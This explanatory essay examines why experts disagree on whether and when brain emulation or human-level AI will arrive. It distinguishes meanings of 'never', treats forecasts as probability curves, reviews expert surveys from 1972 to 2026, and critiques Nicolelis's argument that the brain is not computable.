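# Expert disagreement over artificial brains, and how to weigh forecasts of "never" and "soon"

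## What is being predicted, and what "never" can mean

An artificial brain is hardware or software with the abilities of an animal or human brain. Neuroscientists would like to use one to study how brains work and why they fail, and engineers would like one for what it could do. Nobody has built a working copy of a human brain, or even of a mouse's. Experts disagree about when anyone will, and some say nobody ever will.

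Two statements four years apart show how wide the disagreement is. In 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, said of building a brain, "We can do it within 10 years," at the end of his TED talk in Oxford, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*. The ten years passed without one, as Markram acknowledged in Mackenzie's *The Markram Interviews Part Three*. In 2013 Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University who connects brains to machines, told MIT Technology Review, "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable*).

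Markram and Nicolelis may have been answering different questions, though their answers sound like opposites. Markram opened his talk by describing the goal as a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. The news site MyJoyOnline reported it as a "detailed, functional artificial human brain", which a reader could easily take to mean a machine that thinks like a person. Nicolelis denied that anyone could reproduce a brain, but someone could agree with him and still expect a machine that does what a brain does by other means.

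### The vocabulary of brains

A neuron is a nerve cell that gathers signals from other cells and passes them on as brief electrical pulses. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's pulse affects the next neuron, usually by releasing chemicals. The human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons and up to 1,000 trillion synapses, according to the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In 2025 researchers had complete connectomes only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A connectome shows a nervous system at one moment, but a living brain learns and remembers through changes in its neurons and synapses, called plasticity. A model that learns therefore also needs rules for those changes.

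Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, usually to save energy. Markram said in Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain* that the brain runs on around 20 watts, while the big computers of the future will need many megawatts.

### Three targets

Brain emulation is the most demanding thing people predict: a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings closely enough to behave essentially as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic procedure as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model from the scan.

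They distinguish emulation from simulation, and the difference can be stated formally. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a brain at time *t* and *I* its input. The state changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and the brain produces an output *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model has its own state, rule of change *F* and output rule *G*. It simulates the brain if, starting from a similar state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model that gets the right outputs only because someone chose a clever *G*.

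Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write very much as the diarist did, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The researchers count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. They also set minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, but note that a model can meet these and still be a poor likeness.

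Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model of a brain is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then do something the original might have done, though not necessarily what the original will do next. They do not require a perfect match, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs have nothing in common. No model could track a brain's outputs indefinitely under those conditions.

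Markram's project counts as brain emulation because it aimed to reproduce a brain's inner workings, but its goal was looser than copying one person's brain. His team planned to assemble a typical brain from pooled laboratory data, filling the gaps with statistical estimates, so there would have been no individual original to compare it with.

Brain-inspired AI borrows principles from brains, in its algorithms or chips, without copying any particular brain. It has existed for a long time, and when Kathleen Miles interviewed Nicolelis in 2015, she described Google and Facebook as already building networks of artificial neurons. A forecast that brain-inspired AI will arrive "soon" or "never" is therefore meaningless unless the forecaster specifies how capable it must be.

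A human-level machine is one that does most human work at least as well as a typical person, however it is built. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses a similar definition, artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and measures intelligence entirely by what a system does. A machine can meet these definitions whether or not it is conscious, so a philosopher who denies that any computer could have a mind may still expect one that does most people's jobs.

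A faithful emulation of a human brain would be a human-level machine if it ran at a useful speed and an affordable price, but a human-level machine might have nothing in common with a brain. Anyone's probability for a human-level machine by a given year should therefore be at least as high as their probability for a fast, affordable emulation by that year. A forecaster can consistently say "never" to emulation and "within ten years" to a human-level machine. A forecaster who expects emulation within ten years but never a human-level machine has to assume that the emulation will be too slow, too expensive or too ignorant to do any work.

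Markram assumed something similar. He told Live Science that early models of the human brain would be "nowhere near as intelligent as humans". Someone would still have to teach the model to sense, act and decide, and it would learn in slow motion even on a supercomputer doing a billion billion calculations a second. He was more hopeful about simplified brain models on chips, which he thought would probably outperform any AI system or robot of the time but fall well short of a human brain. So when he promised a brain in ten years, he was promising a detailed model rather than a human-level machine by that date.

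Nicolelis is harder to place. Miles reports that in his book *The Relativistic Brain* he claims nobody can emulate a human brain in a computer. He accepted that people who set out to create a brain do create something, but not the brain as we know it. He also told her that a computer would never produce intuition, which is a claim about a human ability as well as about copying the brain. That leaves open whether a machine without intuition could do most human work, so a forecaster who counts Nicolelis as a "never" on human-level machines is assuming he thinks it couldn't.

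### Four meanings of "never"

Even with the target fixed, "never" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

"Never" can mean that the thing is impossible in principle. Nicolelis's "not computable" is such a claim, since he holds that no algorithm can describe what a brain does. If he is right, more time and money would make no difference. Chalmers lists three ways to resist the argument that emulation will lead to human-level AI. One can say that the brain is more than a machine, that we will never be able to emulate it, or that an emulation need not be intelligent. People who take the third position often sound like the strongest sceptics, but they can accept the forecast that someone will build an emulation that behaves as a person does, and dispute only whether to call it intelligent.

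"Never" can mean that an artificial brain is too hard to build in practice. Sandberg and Bostrom start from the thesis that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute anything that a physical process computes. If that is true, a computer could in principle run whatever a brain runs, but they point out that this does not show that the computation is feasible.

"Too hard" often applies to one step and not to the goal. Blue Brain Project's *Why is this important?* concedes that it may never be possible to measure every feature of even a mouse brain, but adds that this may not be necessary, because biology constrains the parts so tightly that modellers can infer much of what they have not measured. Some practical "nevers" are also forecasts for the distant future. According to the project's FAQ, if consciousness depends on every atomic interaction in the brain, simulating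 them all is unlikely to become possible "for decades, if not centuries".

A third possibility is that the goal can be achieved, but not by the proposed method. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that both positions are compatible with the brain being a mechanical system. Penrose accepts that it is one, but thinks it relies on quantum processes no algorithm captures, and Dreyfus can accept that it is one that does not work by following explicit rules. If so, Penrose and Dreyfus rule out only a class of machines, and an engineer might build a different kind that uses the same processes as the brain. Miles says numerous critics of Markram's later Human Brain Project thought it unrealistic to model the brain in a supercomputer. A neuroscientist can hold this more modest view and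 have no objection to other ways of building a capable machine.

Lastly, an artificial brain may be possible but never built, because nobody chooses to build it or nobody survives to. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and gives disasters, disinclination and active prevention as the main ones. A nuclear war could destroy the necessary industry, for example, or governments could ban the research. The Blue Brain FAQ estimates that a rough first draft of a human brain simulation would take about ten years, given massive funding and an international collaboration, but states that no such project has begun. Markram's talk also gave ten years, but the FAQ counts them from a decision to start the project, and if nobody ever makes that decision, the simulation will never be built.

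The boundaries are not sharp. If an emulation would cost more than any government is willing to pay, we could say that it is too hard to build or that people chose not to build it. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could be classed either way. For forecasting, the choice hardly matters as long as the shortage is counted only once.

It matters how much each meaning of "never" rules out. An argument that digital computers cannot run a brain counts against emulation on those computers but may not count against human-level machines. A war that ended advanced industry would stop all three targets. The meanings also differ in what evidence would count against them. A single working emulation would refute the claim that emulation is impossible in principle, while a claim that it is too difficult in practice weakens gradually as scanning and computing get cheaper.

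### A forecast as a curve

A forecaster who says only "in ten years" or "never" leaves out how sure they are. A fuller forecast gives, for every future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. On a graph, these probabilities form a curve that cannot fall, because anything that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2060. If the forecaster is certain that the event will happen eventually, the curve climbs towards 100%. Otherwise it levels off below 100%, and the remaining gap is the probability that the event never happens.

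Suppose a forecaster gives brain emulation a 10% chance of happening by 2050, a 50% chance by 2100 and an 80% chance of ever happening. This implies a 40% chance that it happens between 2050 and 2100, a 30% chance that it happens after 2100 and a 20% chance that it never happens.

In symbols, let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the event has happened by year *t*, and let *c* be the ceiling, here 0.8. Then

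*F*(*t*) = *c* × *G*(*t*),

where *G*(*t*) is the conditional timeline, the forecast of when the event will happen given that it happens at some time. Dividing the example's figures by 0.8 gives a conditional timeline of 12.5% by 2050 and 62.5% by 2100. The two versions lead to different headline dates. On the full forecast, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened is 2100. On the conditional timeline it comes when *F* reaches 40%, which is around 2087 if the curve rises in a straight line between the two dates. Anyone who asks experts "when will it happen?" and lets them assume that it will is collecting conditional timelines, and these will look earlier than the experts' full forecasts whenever some probability belongs to never.

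A forecaster who gives emulation a 40% chance of ever happening must answer "never" when asked for the year by which it is as likely as not, because their probability never reaches 50%. Nicolelis's "never", taken at face value, is a different forecast that gives emulation no chance of happening by any date.

Most public statements give only part of the curve. In 2010 Chalmers gave two rough points for human-level AI by any route. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. His probability of never was therefore below one-half, but we can't tell how far below. Markram gave less information. He said "We can do it", which is a claim about ability, and followed it with "if we do succeed", but he attached no probability to either.

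The gap at the top of the curve can also have several causes. The 20% in the example might consist of 5% for impossibility in principle, 5% for practical difficulty and 10% for war, bans or indifference. If the forecast is about human-level machines by any route, "not by this route" adds nothing to the gap, because success by another route would still count.

It is also hard to tell "never" from "very late" by waiting. Suppose two forecasters differ only in where they put that last 20%: one assigns it to never, the other to the years after 3000. Their forecasts match for every date until then, so nothing that is or is not built in the next nine centuries could show which of them was right.

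## What surveys of experts have found since 1973

Markram and Nicolelis are only two experts. Researchers have polled larger groups since the early 1970s, and the share answering "never" has ranged from almost nobody to 41%. The surveys asked different questions and allowed different kinds of answers, so a change in the numbers need not mean that expert opinion has changed.

### Michie's poll of computer scientists

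Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published the earliest known survey in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated in 1972 how many years would pass before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie showed their answers only as a line on a graph. He warned that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting the field's progress, so people could only collect opinions.

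Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted the points on the graph as percentages: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to 62%. Michie mentions no "never" answer, so we can't assume that the missing 38% chose it.

The reprinted figures are more likely to be head counts. If so, 44 out of 62 people, or 71%, chose 50 years or more. This fits *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015), which reports that 63 people responded, that their median answer was 50 years, and that almost three-quarters chose 50 years or more.

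On that reading, 18 people expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, 19 chose 50 years and 25 chose longer. We can't tell from the poll how many of the computer scientists thought it would never happen, because those who did could have picked "more than 50 years" or skipped the question, as four or five of the 67 people apparently did.

A smaller survey in 2005 was more directly about the brain. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of 20 surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists a poll by Bainbridge of 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies. They predicted when the knowledge and computing power would exist to build "machines that are functionally equivalent to the human brain", and their median answer was 2085. "Functionally equivalent" could describe a brain emulation or a human-level machine that works in some other way, so the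 date doesn't clearly apply to either. Like Markram's "We can do it", the forecast covers only the ability to build the machine, not whether anyone will.

### AI@50 and the 41% who said "never"

In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the 1956 meeting that launched AI as a field. The organisers asked the audience multiple-choice questions, which people answered on wireless voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed three questions from the first day.

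One question was about the earliest date when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Another was when we would understand the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The last was when we would understand the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised, well enough to do the same.

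| What voters had to date | Answers | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 23 (19%) | 50 (41%) | 50 (41%) |
| Understanding the brain's basic operations well enough | 89 | 44 (49%) | 26 (29%) | 19 (21%) |
| Understanding the brain's architecture well enough | 110 | 51 (46%) | 44 (40%) | 15 (14%) |

The phrase "every other aspect" sets a very high bar, because someone who expects machines to do everything people do except grieve should answer "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports a suggestion by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that some voters may have thought the question covered consciousness too. The wording goes back to the proposal for the 1956 meeting. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, quotes the proposal's conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of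 learning or any other feature of intelligence". The audience was in effect voting on its field's founding idea, and as many people said it would never be achieved as said it would take more than 50 years.

The two questions about the brain are less demanding. They concern human thought without requiring every aspect of intelligence, and they concern when we will know enough, which could be well before anyone builds anything. A voter could expect neuroscientists to work out the brain's architecture by 2030 and also believe, without contradiction, that machines will never reproduce some part of human intelligence.

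Different numbers of people answered each question, so some of the fall in "never" could come from sceptics who stopped voting. We can estimate the most this could explain by assuming that everyone who answered the later questions had also answered the one about every aspect of intelligence. In that case, 13 people dropped out before the architecture question. Even if all 13 had said "never" the first time, 37 of the original 50 sceptics were still voting, and at most 15 of them said "never" again. When the question changed, therefore, at least 22 people switched from "never" to a date.

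The same calculation does not show that anyone changed their mind about basic operations. With 34 people missing, as few as 16 of the sceptics may have voted, which is fewer than the 19 who said "never". The gap between 21% and 14% on the two brain questions is also only four people.

The voters were a mixed group. Müller and Bostrom describe an audience that included many prominent AI researchers, all the living participants of the 1956 meeting, some theoreticians and graduate students with American defence funding. According to AI Impacts, Muehlhauser thought many of the respondents were probably college students. The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general believed in 2006.

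### Asking for probabilities

From 2009, several surveys asked when an event would reach a given probability instead of asking for a single date. The answers still depended on the event. In a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's), the 50% date was 2030 for a machine that could pass a third-grade exam, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test by conversing like a human, and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

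Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, is the best known of this kind. They invited 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. The respondents were 43 people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 at two AGI conferences, 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

Respondents estimated when there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or answer "never". They were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which excludes a "never" caused by war or collapse.

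The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% chance, seven (4.1%) for the 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% chance.

Respondents had to tick "never" for 90% if they thought the probability of such a machine existing would never reach that level, so the 16.5% is not the share who thought it would never exist. If everyone answered consistently, 142 people thought the probability would eventually reach 90% or more, 21 thought it would peak between 50% and 90%, five between 10% and 50%, and two below 10%.

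Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the median for the 50% date, because counting seven of the 170 respondents as later than everyone else moves the middle by only a few places. The mean for that date was 2081, because a few people chose very distant years. A respondent who typed 5000 made the mean later, but one who ticked "never" had no effect on it. If the seven who ticked "never" had typed 5000 instead, the mean would have been about 2200. Leaving out the "never" answers matters more for the 90% date, even for the median. If the 28 who ticked "never" for that date are counted as later than everyone else, the median of the whole group falls about three-fifths of the way through the dated answers, at some year after 2075.

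When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to such a machine, 17.8% of respondents selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". This is hard to reconcile with the other results, since only two people answered "never" when asked when the chance of such a machine would reach 10%. Some respondents may have meant that no single method would be enough, but the answers don't show whether they did.

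The share answering "never" fell from 41% at AI@50 to 4.1% in this survey (at the 50% chance), but the questions differed too much for this to show that scepticism collapsed in six years. This survey asked about machines that could do most jobs, which requires much less than simulating every aspect of human intelligence, the standard at AI@50. AI@50 voters also had to pick a date or "never", while Müller and Bostrom's respondents could express serious doubt and still give a date for a 50% chance.

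Committed sceptics may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of rule-based AI discussed earlier, had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, but he refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics were missing and pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then did. On average, those three did not expect the machine to arrive later than the other respondents did, though three answers are too few to show much.

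"Never" was again a more common answer in a 2016 poll about superintelligence, an intellect surpassing humans in various fields. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are prominent people in the field, when it would arrive. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* reports that 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years and 25% said never. Superintelligence is a harder target than a human-level machine, so fellows who answered "never" could still have expected a human-level machine.

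### Named forecasters

Most surveys are anonymous, so readers can't ask respondents what they meant by a particular answer. Two informal surveys identify who gave at least some of the answers.

For its 2017 article *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked technologists, "When will we have computers as capable as the brain?" The inventor Ray Kurzweil said computers would match humans by 2029 in the areas where humans were still ahead. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher in Switzerland, said "Soon", but supported this with the falling price of computing and a forecast of cheap devices with a brain's raw processing power. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought it might take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Ruchir Puri of IBM gave no date and said machines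 might lack traits such as empathy for a long time.

The economist Robin Hanson expected human-level AI within a century or so if brain emulation works, and in two to four centuries if it doesn't. He had earlier asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability over the previous 20 years. AI Impacts reports that about half the answers were between 5% and 10%, a pace that implies more than 200 years in total. A larger survey in 2016 included similar questions, and at first glance the answers did not imply such long timelines, though nobody had analysed them carefully.

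The roboticist Rodney Brooks rewrote the question to ask when machines would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". He answered that it would take well over 100 years and "Maybe many hundred years". He then asked the same about dogs and answered "Maybe in 50 to 100 years", so it is a mistake to quote that range as his forecast for human-level machines. Crowder (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presented "maybe many hundred years" as the wait for computers as capable as human brains, omitting that Brooks had added consciousness to the target.

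A year later the author Martin Ford interviewed 23 leading figures in AI for the book *Architects of Intelligence*. He asked each of them to name the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance that someone had achieved human-level AI. According to Packt, the book's publisher, 18 gave a year and five declined. Only Kurzweil and Brooks let Ford print their names beside their guesses, which were the earliest (2029) and the latest (2200).

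Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the average of the 18 guesses as 2099. Without Brooks it would be about 2093, so the late average doesn't depend on one person. But the average can't include anyone who thinks the chance will never reach 50%, because the question assumes that it will. Many of those Ford spoke to said the path was highly uncertain, so the five who refused to guess can't simply be counted as "never". In Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, Ford concluded, "This is an unsettled field."

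### Neuroscientists on copying a brain

None of these surveys asked for the date of a brain emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, did ask, in a survey of 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Their definition of an emulation was close to Sandberg and Bostrom's but stricter about behaviour, which had to be indistinguishable from the original's. Respondents said when they would be 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone had emulated at least one roundworm (*C. elegans*), one mouse and one human. The median answers were:

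| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are coarse because respondents had to choose from a list that went up in tens from 2025 to 2095 and then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who expected a human emulation in 2110 had to round by 15 years, and someone who expected one in 2400 had to choose between 2200 and "Never". Some "Never" answers may therefore mean "very late".

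Of the neuroscientists surveyed, 10.3% gave a human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achievable. The nearest figure in Müller and Bostrom's survey is the 1.2% who answered that the chance of a machine that does most jobs would never reach 10%. Firm disbelief was more than eight times as common among the neuroscientists, but the surveys asked about different targets, and Müller and Bostrom did not tell their respondents to allow for disasters.

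The neuroscientists also disagreed about whether a preserved brain would hold the necessary information. Respondents considered a brain fixed with chemicals and then stored at very low temperature, assuming the procedure had worked perfectly. The median probability that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from such a brain was 41%. But the answers clustered near 10% and 75%, and a statistical test supported the split. Reporting only the median hides the disagreement between neuroscientists who think decoding is unlikely and those who think it is likely.

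The median estimate of the chance of building an emulation from a preserved brain was 40% if researchers had only general recordings from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded the activity of that animal's own brain cells. This helps explain how the same group could give even odds of a human emulation by 2125, since the question about dates did not require the emulation to be built from a preserved brain.

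The response rate was 12.1% among specialists in the physical basis of memory and 7.3% among people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312 people who took part, only 230 finished the survey. Some commented that their own answers were "wild speculation" or that the meaning of "emulation" was unclear.

The researchers also have ties to brain preservation. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation and contributed, with McKenzie, to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025). That paper surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. Respondents rated brain emulation as the revival method likely to come first. Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*.

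These interests may well have influenced which questions they asked, but are less likely to have filled the sample with enthusiasts, because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered a gift card of $20 or $75. With so few replies, we still can't rule out that the people who stayed to answer questions about emulation were unusually open to it.

### Conscious machines

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and people who study digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for wellbeing. A conscious brain emulation or a conscious chatbot would qualify, but a machine that could do every job without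 experiencing anything would not.

Their questions separate two meanings of "never" that most surveys combine. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that anyone will ever create one. So the 27% left for "never" is roughly 10 points for digital minds being impossible and 17 points for their being possible but never created. When respondents explained their dates, the obstacle they mentioned most often by far was a catastrophe happening before anyone creates digital minds.

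The median probabilities that a digital mind would exist by a given year were 4.5% for 2025, 20% for 2030, 40% for 2040, 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100. Dividing these by the 73% ceiling gives the probabilities conditional on a digital mind ever existing, and moves the year when the probability reaches 50% from 2050 to about 2038. This is approximate because each figure is the median answer to a separate question.

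Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Only eight of the 66 people who answered gave less than a 50% chance that anyone would ever create a digital mind.

### AI researchers since 2024

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. Since 2016, their main question has been when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the results of the latest round in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts ran that round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

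The date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The question stayed the same, so these dates are better evidence of changing opinion than any comparison between separate surveys, although a different mix of people answered each time.

The latest round also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and here the 50% date was 2098. That is 56 years later than the main date, which is for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. It is also far larger than the 19 years by which the main date had moved since 2016. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why it is so large.

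In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel separately how likely it was that most members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, in what year. It defined AGI as an AI system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

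A headline of "AGI by 2050" would therefore leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Accounting for that chance gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, with even odds by about 2057. The 20% includes both "never" and "after 2100", which the question does not separate.

A more recent poll produced much earlier dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Four people (3.9%) said nobody could achieve it.

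Five months of progress in AI and a different choice of respondents may explain some of the difference from the Forecasting Research Institute's result. The definitions also differ a great deal. One could argue that existing systems already perform "a wide range" of tasks, but it is harder to argue that they perform nearly all tasks in every non-physical occupation.

### What can be compared

The table below gives the main result from each of the larger surveys. A dash means the main result had no separate figure for "never".

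| Survey | People | What they forecast | Main result | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Adult human-level intelligence | Median 50 years | — |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | Median over 50 years | 41% of people |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Machine that does most jobs | 50% chance by 2040 | 4.1% of people, at the 50% chance |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | Superintelligence | Most said over 25 years | 25% of people |
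| Ford, 2018 | 23 | Human-level AI | Mean 2099 for a 50% chance | Five declined to answer |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 | 312 | Human brain emulation | 50% chance by 2125 | 10.3% of people gave it under a 10% chance |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | Machines better at every task | 50% chance by 2042 | — |
| Caviola and Saad, 2025 | 67 | Conscious computer system | 50% chance by 2050 | 27% probability |
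| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Expert panel | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 20% probability of "not before 2100" |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | AGI | 66% said now or within five years | 3.9% of people |

The last column mixes two kinds of quantity. The 41% at AI@50 is a share of people, while the 27% from Caviola and Saad is the probability a typical respondent gave. Suppose 100 experts all give an event a 60% chance of ever happening. If a pollster asks them to choose a date or "never", all 100 may choose a date, and the poll will show no sceptics, even though each expert would put 40% on "never" if asked for probabilities.

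The dates are easiest to compare when the question and the kind of respondent stay the same, as in the AI Impacts series, and much harder to compare when the targets differ. In the second half of 2024, neuroscientists gave even odds of a human brain emulation by 2125, and AI researchers gave even odds of machines that do every task by 2042. Some of that 83-year gap must come from the different targets and some may come from the different professions, but we can't tell how much, because neither group was asked about the other's target.

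## The case that it will never be done

Surveys count the people who answer "never" but seldom record their reasons. The most detailed arguments come from a few scientists and philosophers. Some think no computer could simulate a brain. Others accept that a computer might behave exactly as a person does but deny that it would understand or feel anything.

### Nicolelis and Cicurel on what computers cannot compute

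A function is computable if some algorithm, a finite list of exact instructions, gives the right output for every input. Some functions are not computable. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a brain's behaviour depended on a function like that, no ordinary computer could reproduce it, however fast it ran.

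Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel believe that something of this kind is true of the brain. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), according to a summary from the Nicolelis Lab, they argue that no Turing machine will ever simulate the human brain's capacities. Nicolelis gave the core of the case in his interview with Miles:

1. Alonzo Church and Turing made their thesis about computable functions. They never meant it to cover the natural world, where some phenomena are not computable.
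2. The brain is a complex system that keeps adapting itself, and no algorithm can describe it.
3. A digital computer can only run algorithms.
4. Therefore no digital computer can emulate a brain.

Nicolelis is right about the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns what someone could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. The physicist David Deutsch later proposed the stronger principle that a computer can simulate any finite physical system. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out that this is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Sandberg and Bostrom start from a closely related principle, so nobody has proved that a computer could run a brain.

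That leaves the question open, and premise 2 needs its own support. Nicolelis compares the brain to the stock market, which departs from every equation people fit to it, and to Google searches, which nobody can predict second by second. But a process can be unpredictable and still computable. For example, one rule takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. Anyone with a calculator can follow it, but an error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, so someone who knows the start to six decimal places can forecast only about 20 steps ahead.

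Turing made a similar point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried.

Nicolelis also argues from evolution. A long series of random events produced the brain without a blueprint, and he thinks people cannot reverse-engineer something they did not build. But biologists have worked out how the heart pumps and how genes encode proteins, though they designed neither. Scanning a brain also does not require repeating its evolution.

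A more promising defence of premise 2 starts from the fact that voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain vary continuously, while a computer stores each number with finitely many digits. This difference could matter in principle, because Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1994 that an idealised neural network with infinitely precise connection strengths can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

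But real neurons are noisy, and noise destroys the advantage. If random fluctuations shift a signal by 1% of its range, the cells that receive it can distinguish only about 100 levels, which takes seven binary digits to record, compared with the 53 in a standard computer number. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even tiny amounts of the common kinds of noise leave such networks no more powerful than a finite automaton, which is weaker than a Turing machine.

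Turing had already described how a digital machine could imitate a continuous one. If the continuous machine gave slightly varying answers when asked for the value of pi, a digital computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the same idea when they require only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

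Nicolelis and Cicurel answer that organisms contain a kind of information that cannot be computed. Danaylov (2015) reports in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, an interview with both men, that they call this information "Gödelian" and offer 23 predictions that could prove their theory of the brain wrong. They deserve credit for offering tests, but the predictions could all come true and premise 2 could still be false, unless the theory also showed that no computable approximation is accurate to within the brain's noise.

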